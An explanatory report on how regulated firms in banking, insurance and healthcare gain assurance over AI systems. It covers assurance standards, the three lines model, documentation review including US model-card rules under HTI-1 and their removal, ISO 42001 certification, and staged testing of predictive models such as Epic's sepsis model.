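# How regulated firms check their AI systems: documentation review, testing, audit trails and post-incident analysis

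## What assurance is and who carries it out

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that someone can rely on a stated claim about a system. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants and flag suspicious payments, insurers use them to price policies and sort claims, and hospitals use them to read scans and identify patients at risk. Regulators hold these firms, and the companies that make medical devices, responsible for the results, so the firms need to be able to show that a system is fit for the purpose they use it for. They do this by reading the documentation, testing the system, examining the records of what it did, and analysing what went wrong.

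The AI systems that firms check vary widely. A predictive model turns data about a case into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A generative system produces text, images or code, and is usually built on a large language model. An agent is a generative system that takes actions through software tools over several steps, such as looking up an account, drafting a reply and issuing a refund. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued together in April, covers predictive models but excludes generative systems and agents as too new and fast-changing.

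### The parts of assurance

The most exact definition of assurance comes from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. Its accompanying framework lists five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, enough good evidence, and a written report. The three parties are whoever is responsible for the subject, whoever judges it, and the people who will rely on the judgement. Much of the checking inside a bank or hospital never ends in a formal report of this kind, but one can still look for the same elements in it.

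It helps to start with a claim that can be checked, and "the model is accurate" is too vague. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for firms that deploy agents, requires the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. A lender might write a checkable claim about version 3.2 of its default model (the figures are invented): given one of last year's applicants who later defaulted and one who did not, the model assigns the defaulter the higher risk at least 75 times in 100, with a margin of error of two either way.

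The criterion is the benchmark, here the 75 in 100. The IAASB says criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague expectations. Its example is customer satisfaction. One assessor might count the complaints a company resolved and another the customers who came back within three months, and the two could reach opposite conclusions. A customer-service chatbot poses the same problem, since a firm can count either the calls the chatbot ended or the callers who got a correct answer.

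Gathering more evidence may not make up for poor quality. As a rule of thumb, with exceptions, the IAASB ranks evidence from outside the responsible firm above evidence from inside it, the assessor's direct observations above second-hand accounts, and records made at the time above later recollections.

The accountants' code of ethics requires assessors to have both independence of mind and independence in appearance, because an assessor who is fair-minded but not believed is of no use to the people relying on the report. It lists the threats to independence as self-interest, self-review (checking one's own earlier work), advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

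"Audit" is a narrower term than "assurance", though people often use the two interchangeably. *AI Assurance* (2025), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, distinguishes them by describing an audit as a check on whether a firm complies with laws, industry standards or its own policies. A firm with weak policies can pass an audit against them and still have a bad system.

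### Model, system and use

A firm can check an AI model, the system or its use, and a check on one does not replace checks on the others. The model is the formula or trained network that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the model together with everything that feeds it and carries its output, including data connections, prompts, filters and screens. Use is what people do with the output in their work.

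British family doctors use QRISK2, a statistical formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, when deciding whom to offer statins. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), reported that code mapping errors in SystmOne, a patient-record system from the company TPP, may have given patients scores that were too high or too low. The formula was sound, but according to an NHS England letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, errors arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record. Doctors avoided them if they cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, or used QRISK2 online. Scores may have been wrong since 2009, and Digital Health (2016) reported that up to 270,000 patients were affected. The MHRA judged the overall risk to those patients low.

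Testing the formula alone would not have revealed this. Only a test that ran real patient records through SystmOne could have, which is why *AI-GRACE* calls for tests that follow the actual integration path. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly concludes that evidence about a model is one part of the evidence about a system, and that auditors should limit their conclusions to the system as deployed.

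The line between model and system is harder to draw with generative systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that their behaviour depends heavily on the prompts, the documents they retrieve, the tools they can use and the way people work with them. The supplier may also update the model without giving the system's owner a say, so a hospital may be running a different system in June from the one it tested in March.

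The gap between how a system performs alone and how it performs in use can be just as large. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some had a chatbot to consult, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because people had left out symptoms. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group's result. Information was lost first in what people told the model and then in what they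 took from its replies. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over, but the reason for measuring the model alone, its replies in conversation and the user's final answer still applies.

A poor AI model can still produce good results in use if experienced staff quietly correct its errors. Those results will get worse when the staff get busy or leave.

### The three lines of defence

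Large firms commonly divide this work among three groups. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) traces the arrangement to at least 2003, when Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) turned it into a widely used model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The current version, dated 8 July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*.

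The first line is the team that builds or uses the system. That team is responsible for the system's risks. In a bank, this might be the lending department, whose staff rely every day on a model that predicts loan defaults.

The second line is the risk, compliance or validation function. In validation, people able to challenge the developers assess whether a model performs as expected for its intended use. The Federal Reserve wants validators to provide "effective challenge", which requires the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get something changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but even an expert validator provides very little assurance if the lending department can ignore them.

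Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether people follow the policies. It does not normally validate the model again. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) attributes much of internal audit's independence to its reporting line to the board, which lets auditors raise a problem without going through the managers who caused it.

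In practice, the lines overlap. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the IIA's 2026 wording for the second line (expertise, support, monitoring and challenge) is so broad that information security, finance and even production supervisors might fit it. Marks also doubts that risk managers provide assurance at all, and sees them as helping managers make decisions. This matters for AI because a validator who advised the developers on which data to use and later signs off the model is reviewing their own work, though the organisation chart will not show it.

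The lines do not always share what they find. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature arrangement for combining their work.

Internal auditors can examine the model, the surrounding system or the firm's governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares these options. Audits of the model give the most direct view of dangerous behaviour but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and stay current for longer, but they show dangerous behaviour less directly. The paper is about developers of the most advanced models, and its ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, but a bank's audit department faces much the same trade-off.

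### Assessors, vendors and supervisors

Independent assessors from outside the firm, such as accounting firms and testing companies, bring skills and distance. The firm they assess usually pays them, so the accountants' code has rules on fees and on long association with a client. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, written for auditors, notes that ISO 42006, the standard for auditing AI management systems, does not extend to individual AI systems. A company can therefore hold a certificate for how it manages AI even if no outside assessor has tested the product a hospital is about to buy.

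Vendors, the companies that supply a model or AI product, hold much of the evidence about it and benefit when that evidence looks favorable. They may also withhold the code, training data or method. The Federal Reserve accepts that this makes validation harder, but still expects banks to understand a vendor's model and monitor its results.

Supervisors, the public bodies that oversee regulated firms, can investigate and demand information. Some ask for outside evidence. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, has asked for an independent audit in past investigations. Even so, firms remain responsible for complying. In its part of the DRCF article, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority says that assurance techniques may help firms comply but do not remove that responsibility.

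### Levels of assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states that the firm has complied with the law in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts more risk, and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the firm has not complied.

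The wording used for limited assurance can sound as comforting as that for reasonable assurance. But limited assurance only has to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, and it can fall anywhere from there to just short of reasonable assurance. Readers therefore need the report's summary of procedures to understand what the conclusion means. Reasonable assurance also has limits, because assessors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An assessor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, and if the supplier keeps changing the system, the months afterward may matter more.

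### Design and operating effectiveness

Much of an assessor's work is examining the controls around an AI system, the routines meant to prevent or catch errors, rather than the system itself. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, distinguishes two properties of a control in *AS 2201*, its standard for examining controls over financial reporting. A control has design effectiveness if it would do its job when competent people with the right authority carry it out as written. It has operating effectiveness if such people actually carry it out that way.

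Suppose a landlord requires the caretaker to press the test button on every smoke alarm on the first Monday of each month, replace any dead batteries and sign a card by the door. The design is hard to fault, but the caretaker signs the card every month without ever having pressed a button.

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest, and the caretaker's alarm checks illustrate the order. If the auditor asks about the alarms (inquiry), the caretaker says they are fine. If the auditor watches (observation), the caretaker presses the buttons, at least that day. If the auditor checks the card (inspection), it has twelve signatures. The auditor discovers that an alarm is dead only by pressing the button (re-performance). The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. A lender's rule that a loan officer must review every refusal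 the model proposes needs to be tested in the same way.

Even when people carry out a control faithfully, it may not work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) therefore scores whether a team has a procedure for evaluating its model under realistic conditions separately from whether the model performs well under them, so a team can get full marks for its process and still fail on the outcome.

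### The four methods

| Method | What it examines | When | What it produces | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation review | What people have written about the system, against requirements and the evidence behind it | Before purchase or approval, and after major changes | Gaps, questions, conditions for approval | Faults nobody wrote down; controls nobody performs |
| Testing | Outputs on chosen cases, from the model alone or the whole system | Before launch, after changes, and at intervals in use | Measured performance against a criterion | Conditions absent from the test; misuse, if the test leaves out the users |
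| Audit trails | Time-ordered records of inputs, versions, outputs and human actions | During use and afterwards | A reconstruction of a particular decision | Whatever the system did not log; errors that look normal in the log |
| Post-incident analysis | A failure or near miss and the conditions around it | After the event | Causes, and changes to the system or its checks | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

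The QRISK2 errors show how the methods depend on one another. A reviewer reading the formula's documentation would have found nothing wrong, and a test with hand-typed data would have passed. Once TPP had found the fault, it could list the people whose original and recalculated scores fell on different sides of a treatment threshold, because patients' records still held the old scores. But TPP recalculated from each patient's latest data, not the data from the time of the original score. The letter in Pulse warned doctors that a higher score might therefore be due to the correction or just to the patient being older.

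## Documentation review: what reviewers read and what it can show

Firms usually review a system's documentation first, because a vendor can send it long before giving anyone access to a running system. A review costs little and can stop a bad purchase early. It can also become a formality, and its value depends heavily on whether the reviewer ever checks the documents' claims against other evidence.

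### The steps of a review

Suppose a hospital wants to check a model that predicts which patients will be back within 30 days of going home. A vendor supplies the model as part of the hospital's patient-record software. (The case and its figures are invented.)

The reviewer starts with the hospital's inventory, which should list every AI system in use with its owner, version and purpose. If the model is missing, that is the first finding. This can easily happen when a vendor switches on a new feature in a routine software update, or when the hospital's own analysts build a tool and don't think of it as a product. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centers, treats a hospital that builds its own readmission model as a developer, which has to produce the same documents as any other developer.

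Next, the reviewer requests the file from the owner and the vendor, which should include the raw material as well as descriptions of it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* asks for the data behind the system, the models, the documentation for every stage, and the source code, including the code that analysed the experimental results. If the vendor withholds some of this as confidential, the reviewer should record which items and why, so that no one mistakes a review done without the test data for one that found the data sound.

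The reviewer then checks that the file is complete by comparing it with a list of what it should contain. The list may come from the firm's own policy, a regulator, or a law such as the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation. Empty fields are easy to spot, but fields whose contents don't answer the question are harder to deal with. For example, the field for test data might be filled with "Validated on a large and diverse population", which gives no number, place or date.

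For the consistency check, the reviewer compares the documents, each of which looks fine on its own. The vendor's brochure promotes the model as a way to find patients who would benefit from a follow-up call, but the technical report describes a model that predicts readmission. Those are different groups, since some patients will be readmitted no matter how many calls they get. The validation report covers version 2.0, but the hospital is about to install version 2.3. The training data run to the end of 2021 and the test data start in January 2021, so some patients may be in both, which would make the results look better than they should.

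The reviewer then picks a sample of claims and traces each one back to raw evidence. In the vendor's summary, the model's ranking ability is 0.79, meaning it gives the higher risk to the right patient in 79 of 100 pairs. The reviewer asks for the predictions and outcomes behind that figure, counts the patients and recalculates it. If one claim in ten lacks sound evidence, the probability of finding at least one bad claim by tracing *n* at random is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten claims and 95% for 29. Most reviewers won't have time for 29, so it makes sense to start with the claims on which the purchase depends, although a hand-picked sample gives no fair estimate of how many of the other claims are wrong.

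Finally, the reviewer records the gaps. A useful entry describes what is missing, why it matters and when it is due, and names who will supply it, because a gap that no one is assigned to close will probably still be there at next year's review. The hospital can then close the gap with new evidence, approve the model on a condition (such as a test on its own patients before launch), have a named manager accept the risk, or reject the model.

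### What a full file holds

| Item | What the reviewer looks for | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended users and population, the decision the output informs, uses the developer warns against | A model built for one job and bought for another |
| Data | Source, dates, who is in the data and who is not, how the developers defined the outcome | Missing groups; an outcome that is a poor stand-in for what the firm cares about, such as cost of care for need of care |
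| Design choices | Inputs, type of model, alert threshold, and the reasons for each | An input that staff record only after the decision; a threshold that produces more alerts than staff can answer |
| Test results | Sample size, place, period, version, margin of error, results for subgroups | Tests only on the developer's own data; a good average that hides a bad result for one group |
| Limits | Known failures, and conditions in which nobody has tested the model | A fault the vendor knows about and the users don't |
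| Change history | Each version, what changed, and which tests the developers repeated | Test results older than the version in use |
| Approvals | Names, dates, conditions and objections | Sign-off before testing finished; an approver who built the model; conditions nobody met |

Reviewers can learn a lot from dates and names, which they can check without technical skill. For example, an approval dated a week before the test report needs an explanation, whatever the report contains.

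A reviewer should also ask who paid for a tool and how its supplier earns money. For example, Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance, and its vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The payment terms do not prove that money caused the AI's refusals, but a reviewer who had read them would have known to test for wrongful refusals first.

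### The American experiment with model cards

A model card is a short, standard description of a model's purpose, training data, performance and unsuitable uses. The United States requires such cards for predictive tools in health records, but is about to drop the requirement.

The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, which runs a certification program for health-record software. Participation is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs, so most developers have a strong reason to take part. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, reported that 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had a certified record system in 2021.

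ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. Certified software already had to identify who had developed and funded a decision-support tool, what research it drew on and when it was last revised. HTI-1 extended the list to 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts, and developers had until the end of 2024 to supply them. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among the additions the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and any use of demographic or social data about patients. Other attributes covered validation, performance and plans for upkeep. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools and keep the information current.

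HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum standard for performance, so a developer could comply while disclosing mediocre results. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, ONC wanted to enable hospitals and doctors to judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. For several attributes, the developer could even comply by stating that no information was available. These included external validation (testing on data from a place or period not used to build the model) and performance on the hospital's own patients. An honest "not available" for external validation is still one of the most useful things a buyer can read.

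ASTP/ONC proposed removing the cards on 29 December 2025, less than a year after they became mandatory. The proposal, HTI-5, would have deleted 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven more. ONC ultimately deleted only 14, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it kept the privacy, security, usability and quality-management requirements. But it still removed the source attributes for predictive tools, the duty to manage those tools' risks, and the duty to keep the attributes and risk management up to date. ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the cards remain compulsory until it takes effect on 28 December.

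#### The case for removal

The general aim of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is to reduce the burden on developers. ONC expects this to give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need, and expects lower barriers to certification to increase competition and choice. Nonalgorithmic summarises three reasons specific to the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

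Politics also played a part. HTI-1 had cited two Biden executive orders, on racial equity and on safe AI, and ASTP/ONC notes in its proposal that President Trump revoked both in January 2025. A comment letter from the American College of Radiology (ACR) lists compliance with Trump's own order on removing barriers to AI among the proposal's grounds. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as another ground.

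#### The case against, and how the two compare

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that clinicians had never been the main readers. A hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams need the card to decide whether a tool should go live and later to compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did. The California Attorney General (2026) likened the card to a nutrition label, which is meant for consumers. An aircraft's maintenance log is a closer comparison, because airlines should keep one even though hardly any passengers read it.

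Both sides may be right about who reads the cards. ONC's observation about clinicians is a good reason to stop requiring developers to build screens that show 31 attributes at the bedside, but a much weaker reason to stop requiring them to produce the information at all. The commenters' argument would be stronger with figures on how many hospital committees used the cards and how often a card changed a decision, though the cards had been in use for less than a year before the proposal, which left little time to find out.

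The cost argument is hard to assess because ONC's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings, or about $108 million a year, covers the whole rule, not just the cards. Some of the developers' complaints also concerned a different requirement. They told ASTP/ONC that supporting predictive tools built on any item in a federal standard data set was expensive and of doubtful value, because the set includes items the tools are unlikely to use, such as phone numbers. ONC could have changed that requirement and kept the cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record software, welcomed several of the final rule's changes in its first statement but didn't mention the cards.

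Leaving safety to other regulators would miss many of the decision-support tools inside health records, because they fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic points out that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum for those tools, and a tool that is equally bad for everyone could still meet it.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large academic center can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may find it harder, particularly since three companies (Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH) supply most of the country's record systems, according to ASTP/ONC. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* lists the source attributes as required for any clinical AI tool entering a hospital. It argues to reluctant vendors that refusing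 puts them in breach of federal certification, but that argument holds only until 28 December.

On balance, the agency has a good case for removing the cards from clinicians' screens but a poor one for dropping the duty to disclose, because its best evidence is about the readers to whom the documents were least useful.

### How complete the documents are

Researchers have measured what AI documentation leaves out, mostly by counting the items present in public files. In medicine, they usually rely on the summary the FDA publishes when it authorises a device.

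In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Fifty-nine summaries did not give the number of patients or cases in the test, and 93 did not mention testing at more than one site. All but four of the devices had only retrospective tests, in which developers run a model on old records instead of following new patients.

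*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found much the same on a larger scale, covering 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% left out their ages. Only 46.1% gave detailed performance results. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 75 could not tell from most of these summaries whether anyone had tested the device on people that old.

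The FDA receives a much fuller confidential submission than the public summary, so the missing ages may be in the agency's files. This makes little difference to a buyer until the vendor provides them, so a reviewer should ask the vendor about each gap in the summary.

Documents written for customers have gaps too. Before HTI-1 existed, Lu, Callahan, Patel and colleagues (2022) examined the briefs that Epic gave hospitals about 12 of its prediction models. They pooled the 220 items recommended in 15 published reporting guidelines and found that a typical brief covered about two-fifths of those that applied. This was a strict standard, since nobody had required Epic to follow all 15 guidelines at once.

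Developers who can choose what to document seem to write more readily about what they did than about how well it worked. Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Developers most often filled in the section on training, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those they most often left out. Many of these are hobby or research models, and a bank's vendor has stronger reasons to be thorough, but evaluation and limitations are the sections that a reviewer in a regulated firm needs most.

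All of these studies recorded whether an item was present, but none checked its accuracy against the raw data. They also don't establish that better-documented models work better. A complete file can also mislead, which is partly why systems can pass a documentation review and fail in use.

### An instrument that rates process and outcome separately

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, gives outside assessors a procedure intended to do more than count. It combines documents with interviews and separately rates how a team worked and the results.

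The assessor first finds a named person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and people the system affects. The assessor interviews them about the system's life, from the original business case to monitoring after launch, and uses a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage to decide which topics to question each person on most closely. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents.

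The assessor uses this material to fill in a grid. Each stage has several topics, and each topic gets one rating for process and one for outcome on a four-step scale: lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's way of working. The process is rated industry-leading if the team has thought about how the system will fit into existing work and has won approval for any changes. The outcome is rated lagging if the old way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

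The whole system then gets one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, so a vendor can't get a clean result by refusing to share evidence. The others are for falling short of baseline expectations, for meeting the baseline without evidence of best practice, and for meeting best practice. The topics carry equal weight, which keeps the grid simple but is hard to justify as a rule for every system. For a model that sets drug doses, a poor test result should count for more than a poor business case.

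The team tried the instrument on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already retired. The team interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other was a system for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. There the team interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. They also showed the framework to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, half of whom worked or had worked at large financial companies.

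This is a modest test, and the paper describes its own evidence as exploratory. The researchers built the grid partly from what they learned in the first pilot, so only the second pilot resembles a test of the finished grid. They applied it themselves, and no outside assessor has shown that two people using it would give the same system the same grade. The experts reacted to a ten-minute presentation and did not use the grid. Neither pilot included anyone from the affected communities, which is a real gap for a tool that helps decide who gets housing. The paper says a proper test would take years and randomly assign organisations to the procedure or to something else.

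Even so, the instrument has more evidence behind it than most comparable tools. The paper cites an earlier review by Kuehnert and colleagues, which found that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Vendors often answer a request for documents with a certificate. The best known for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs its AI. They cover who approves a new use, how staff assess risks and effects on people, how staff handle suppliers and complaints, and how managers check that all this happens.

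To get a certificate, a company decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It also writes a statement listing which of the standard's controls it applies and why it leaves any out. Auditors from a certification body first read the documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the documented routines. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

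The certificate is therefore some evidence that the company has an orderly process for managing AI and that staff followed it in the samples the auditors took. This matters because a vendor that can't keep a list of its own models is unlikely to tell customers promptly when one changes. But the auditors do not measure whether a particular model is accurate, fair or safe, or certify that it complies with the law.

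ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers what certification bodies' auditors need to know and how they should conduct an audit, among other things. It makes a certificate more trustworthy as a statement about the management system, but, as the first section noted, the certificate does not cover individual AI systems.

A reviewer who receives a certificate should read its scope first, since it may cover a different division or leave out the product on sale. The reviewer should then read the statement of controls, because the exclusions can be more informative than the certificate. After that, the certificate is most useful for requesting specific documents by name. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and to keep records of both, so a certified vendor whose product is in scope should have those assessments on file.

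## Testing predictive models before and after they go live

Even in a complete file, the only test results are the vendor's, usually obtained on data the vendor chose. A firm has to test a model itself to find out how it performs on the firm's own patients or borrowers. Predictive models are easier to test than generative systems because the event they predict either happens or doesn't, so the firm can compare predictions with outcomes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases to count and when to count them.

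### What the numbers mean

Testers usually begin with discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs ranked correctly. Suppose two patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have scores of 70 and 30, and three patients without it have 50, 20 and 10. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score in five of them, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and ranking patients at random gives 0.5 on average. The readmission model in the previous section had an AUC of 0.79.

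To act on a score, a hospital needs a threshold above which the software alerts staff. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who trigger an alert, specificity is the share of people without it who don't, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it is useful for comparing models but can't be used to estimate how many alerts a ward will get.

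Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 50 of them should default. Halving every predicted risk would not change the ranking of borrowers, so the AUC would stay the same. But a bank that used the halved figures would charge too little for its loans and set aside too little for losses. Some models don't produce probabilities. Epic's sepsis model, for example, scores patients from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

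In a subgroup comparison, testers calculate the same measures separately for groups such as men and women or older and younger patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for Epic's model at three hospitals near Boston. The overall figures looked good, with an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88%. But among patients under 34, the alert missed nearly two-thirds of sepsis cases, although this group had only 54 cases, so its sensitivity has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Among patients over 69, the alert went off for about a third of those who never developed sepsis, and the AUC was only 0.75. Race and sex made much less difference than age.

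Testing on a mixed population can also make a model look better than it is for the patients who matter most. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.89 over all hospital visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. In most visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and a model can fairly easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis.

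### Why a vendor's result does not transfer by itself

A model's alerts can be much less reliable in one hospital than in another, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 10,000 patients.

| | 2% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 160 | 800 |
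| False alerts (10% of everyone else) | 980 | 900 |
| All alerts | 1,140 | 1,700 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 47% |

The difference comes entirely from the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. When the condition is rare, 10% of the healthy patients is a much larger number than 80% of the sick ones. If a vendor tests its model where prevalence is 10%, it can honestly report that almost half the alerts are right. A hospital where prevalence is 2% will find that only one in seven is, and its nurses may soon stop paying attention. The general formula is:

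positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A buyer can put the prevalence among its own patients into this formula before signing a contract, but the result is only a first estimate because sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, 14% of alerts were right for the oldest patients and 23% for the youngest, even though sepsis was ten times as common among the oldest. This was because many older patients without sepsis also had high scores. With fixed sensitivity and specificity, the formula would have predicted more reliable alerts for the oldest group.

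The same threshold can also give very different results at two sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared two tests of Epic's index for predicting death within a year, both with a threshold of 45. The index flagged 63% of the patients who died in a group with advanced cancer, but only 23% in a general population aged 65 or over. Before relying on a vendor's test result, a buyer therefore needs either a reason to think its own patients are similar to those tested or a test of its own.

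### From the hold-out test to limited release

A careful firm tests a model in stages, each closer to real use. The first is usually a hold-out test, in which the developers set aside a random part of their data, build the model on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. This catches overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of the cases used to build it and does badly on new ones. But both parts of the data come from the same organisation, the same years and the same record-keeping, so a hold-out test won't reveal faults common to both parts.

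Testing a model on data from a later period can reveal that a pattern no longer holds. A model that predicts loan defaults, built on loans from years of low interest rates, might pass its hold-out test and then fail on loans made after rates rose. Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's model on visits to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, from the first five months of 2023, and tested it on visits from March to August 2024.

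Testing a model on data from a later period already counts as external validation. Testing it at another site can also reveal whether it depends on one organisation's equipment, coding habits or mix of patients. Performance can differ widely even between neighbouring sites. Patel and colleagues list results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

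All of these tests can use old records, which may hide practical problems. For example, a record might show a blood test result without making it obvious that the result arrived two hours after the model needed it. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model scores live cases alongside the existing process, but staff don't see the scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using this stage to check accuracy and to look for missing data, delays, and types of patients the model was never meant for.

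The current version of Epic's sepsis model can't produce reliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in four US health systems and had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. The model could not have warned anyone about those patients. The share depends on how quickly a hospital takes and processes blood, so a hospital can only find out its own share by measuring it.

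Silent running also lets a team choose settings before a mistake can hurt anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an NHS project that ran its software in shadow mode first, then used the results to configure it and prepare the required safety documents. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI in clinical use, found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare. If a vendor says it ran one, a buyer should therefore ask how long it lasted and what the vendor compared the scores with.

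The main limit of a silent test is that the model can't affect anyone's work. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a test can't directly establish whether a tool reduces workload. To find that out, a hospital has to use the model on a few wards, or a lender on a small share of applications, and compare them with the rest. Staff might ignore the alerts, trust them too much, or spend so long on them that other work suffers. *TRIAGE* (2026) therefore recommends measuring changes in decisions, time to diagnosis, further tests and patients' outcomes.

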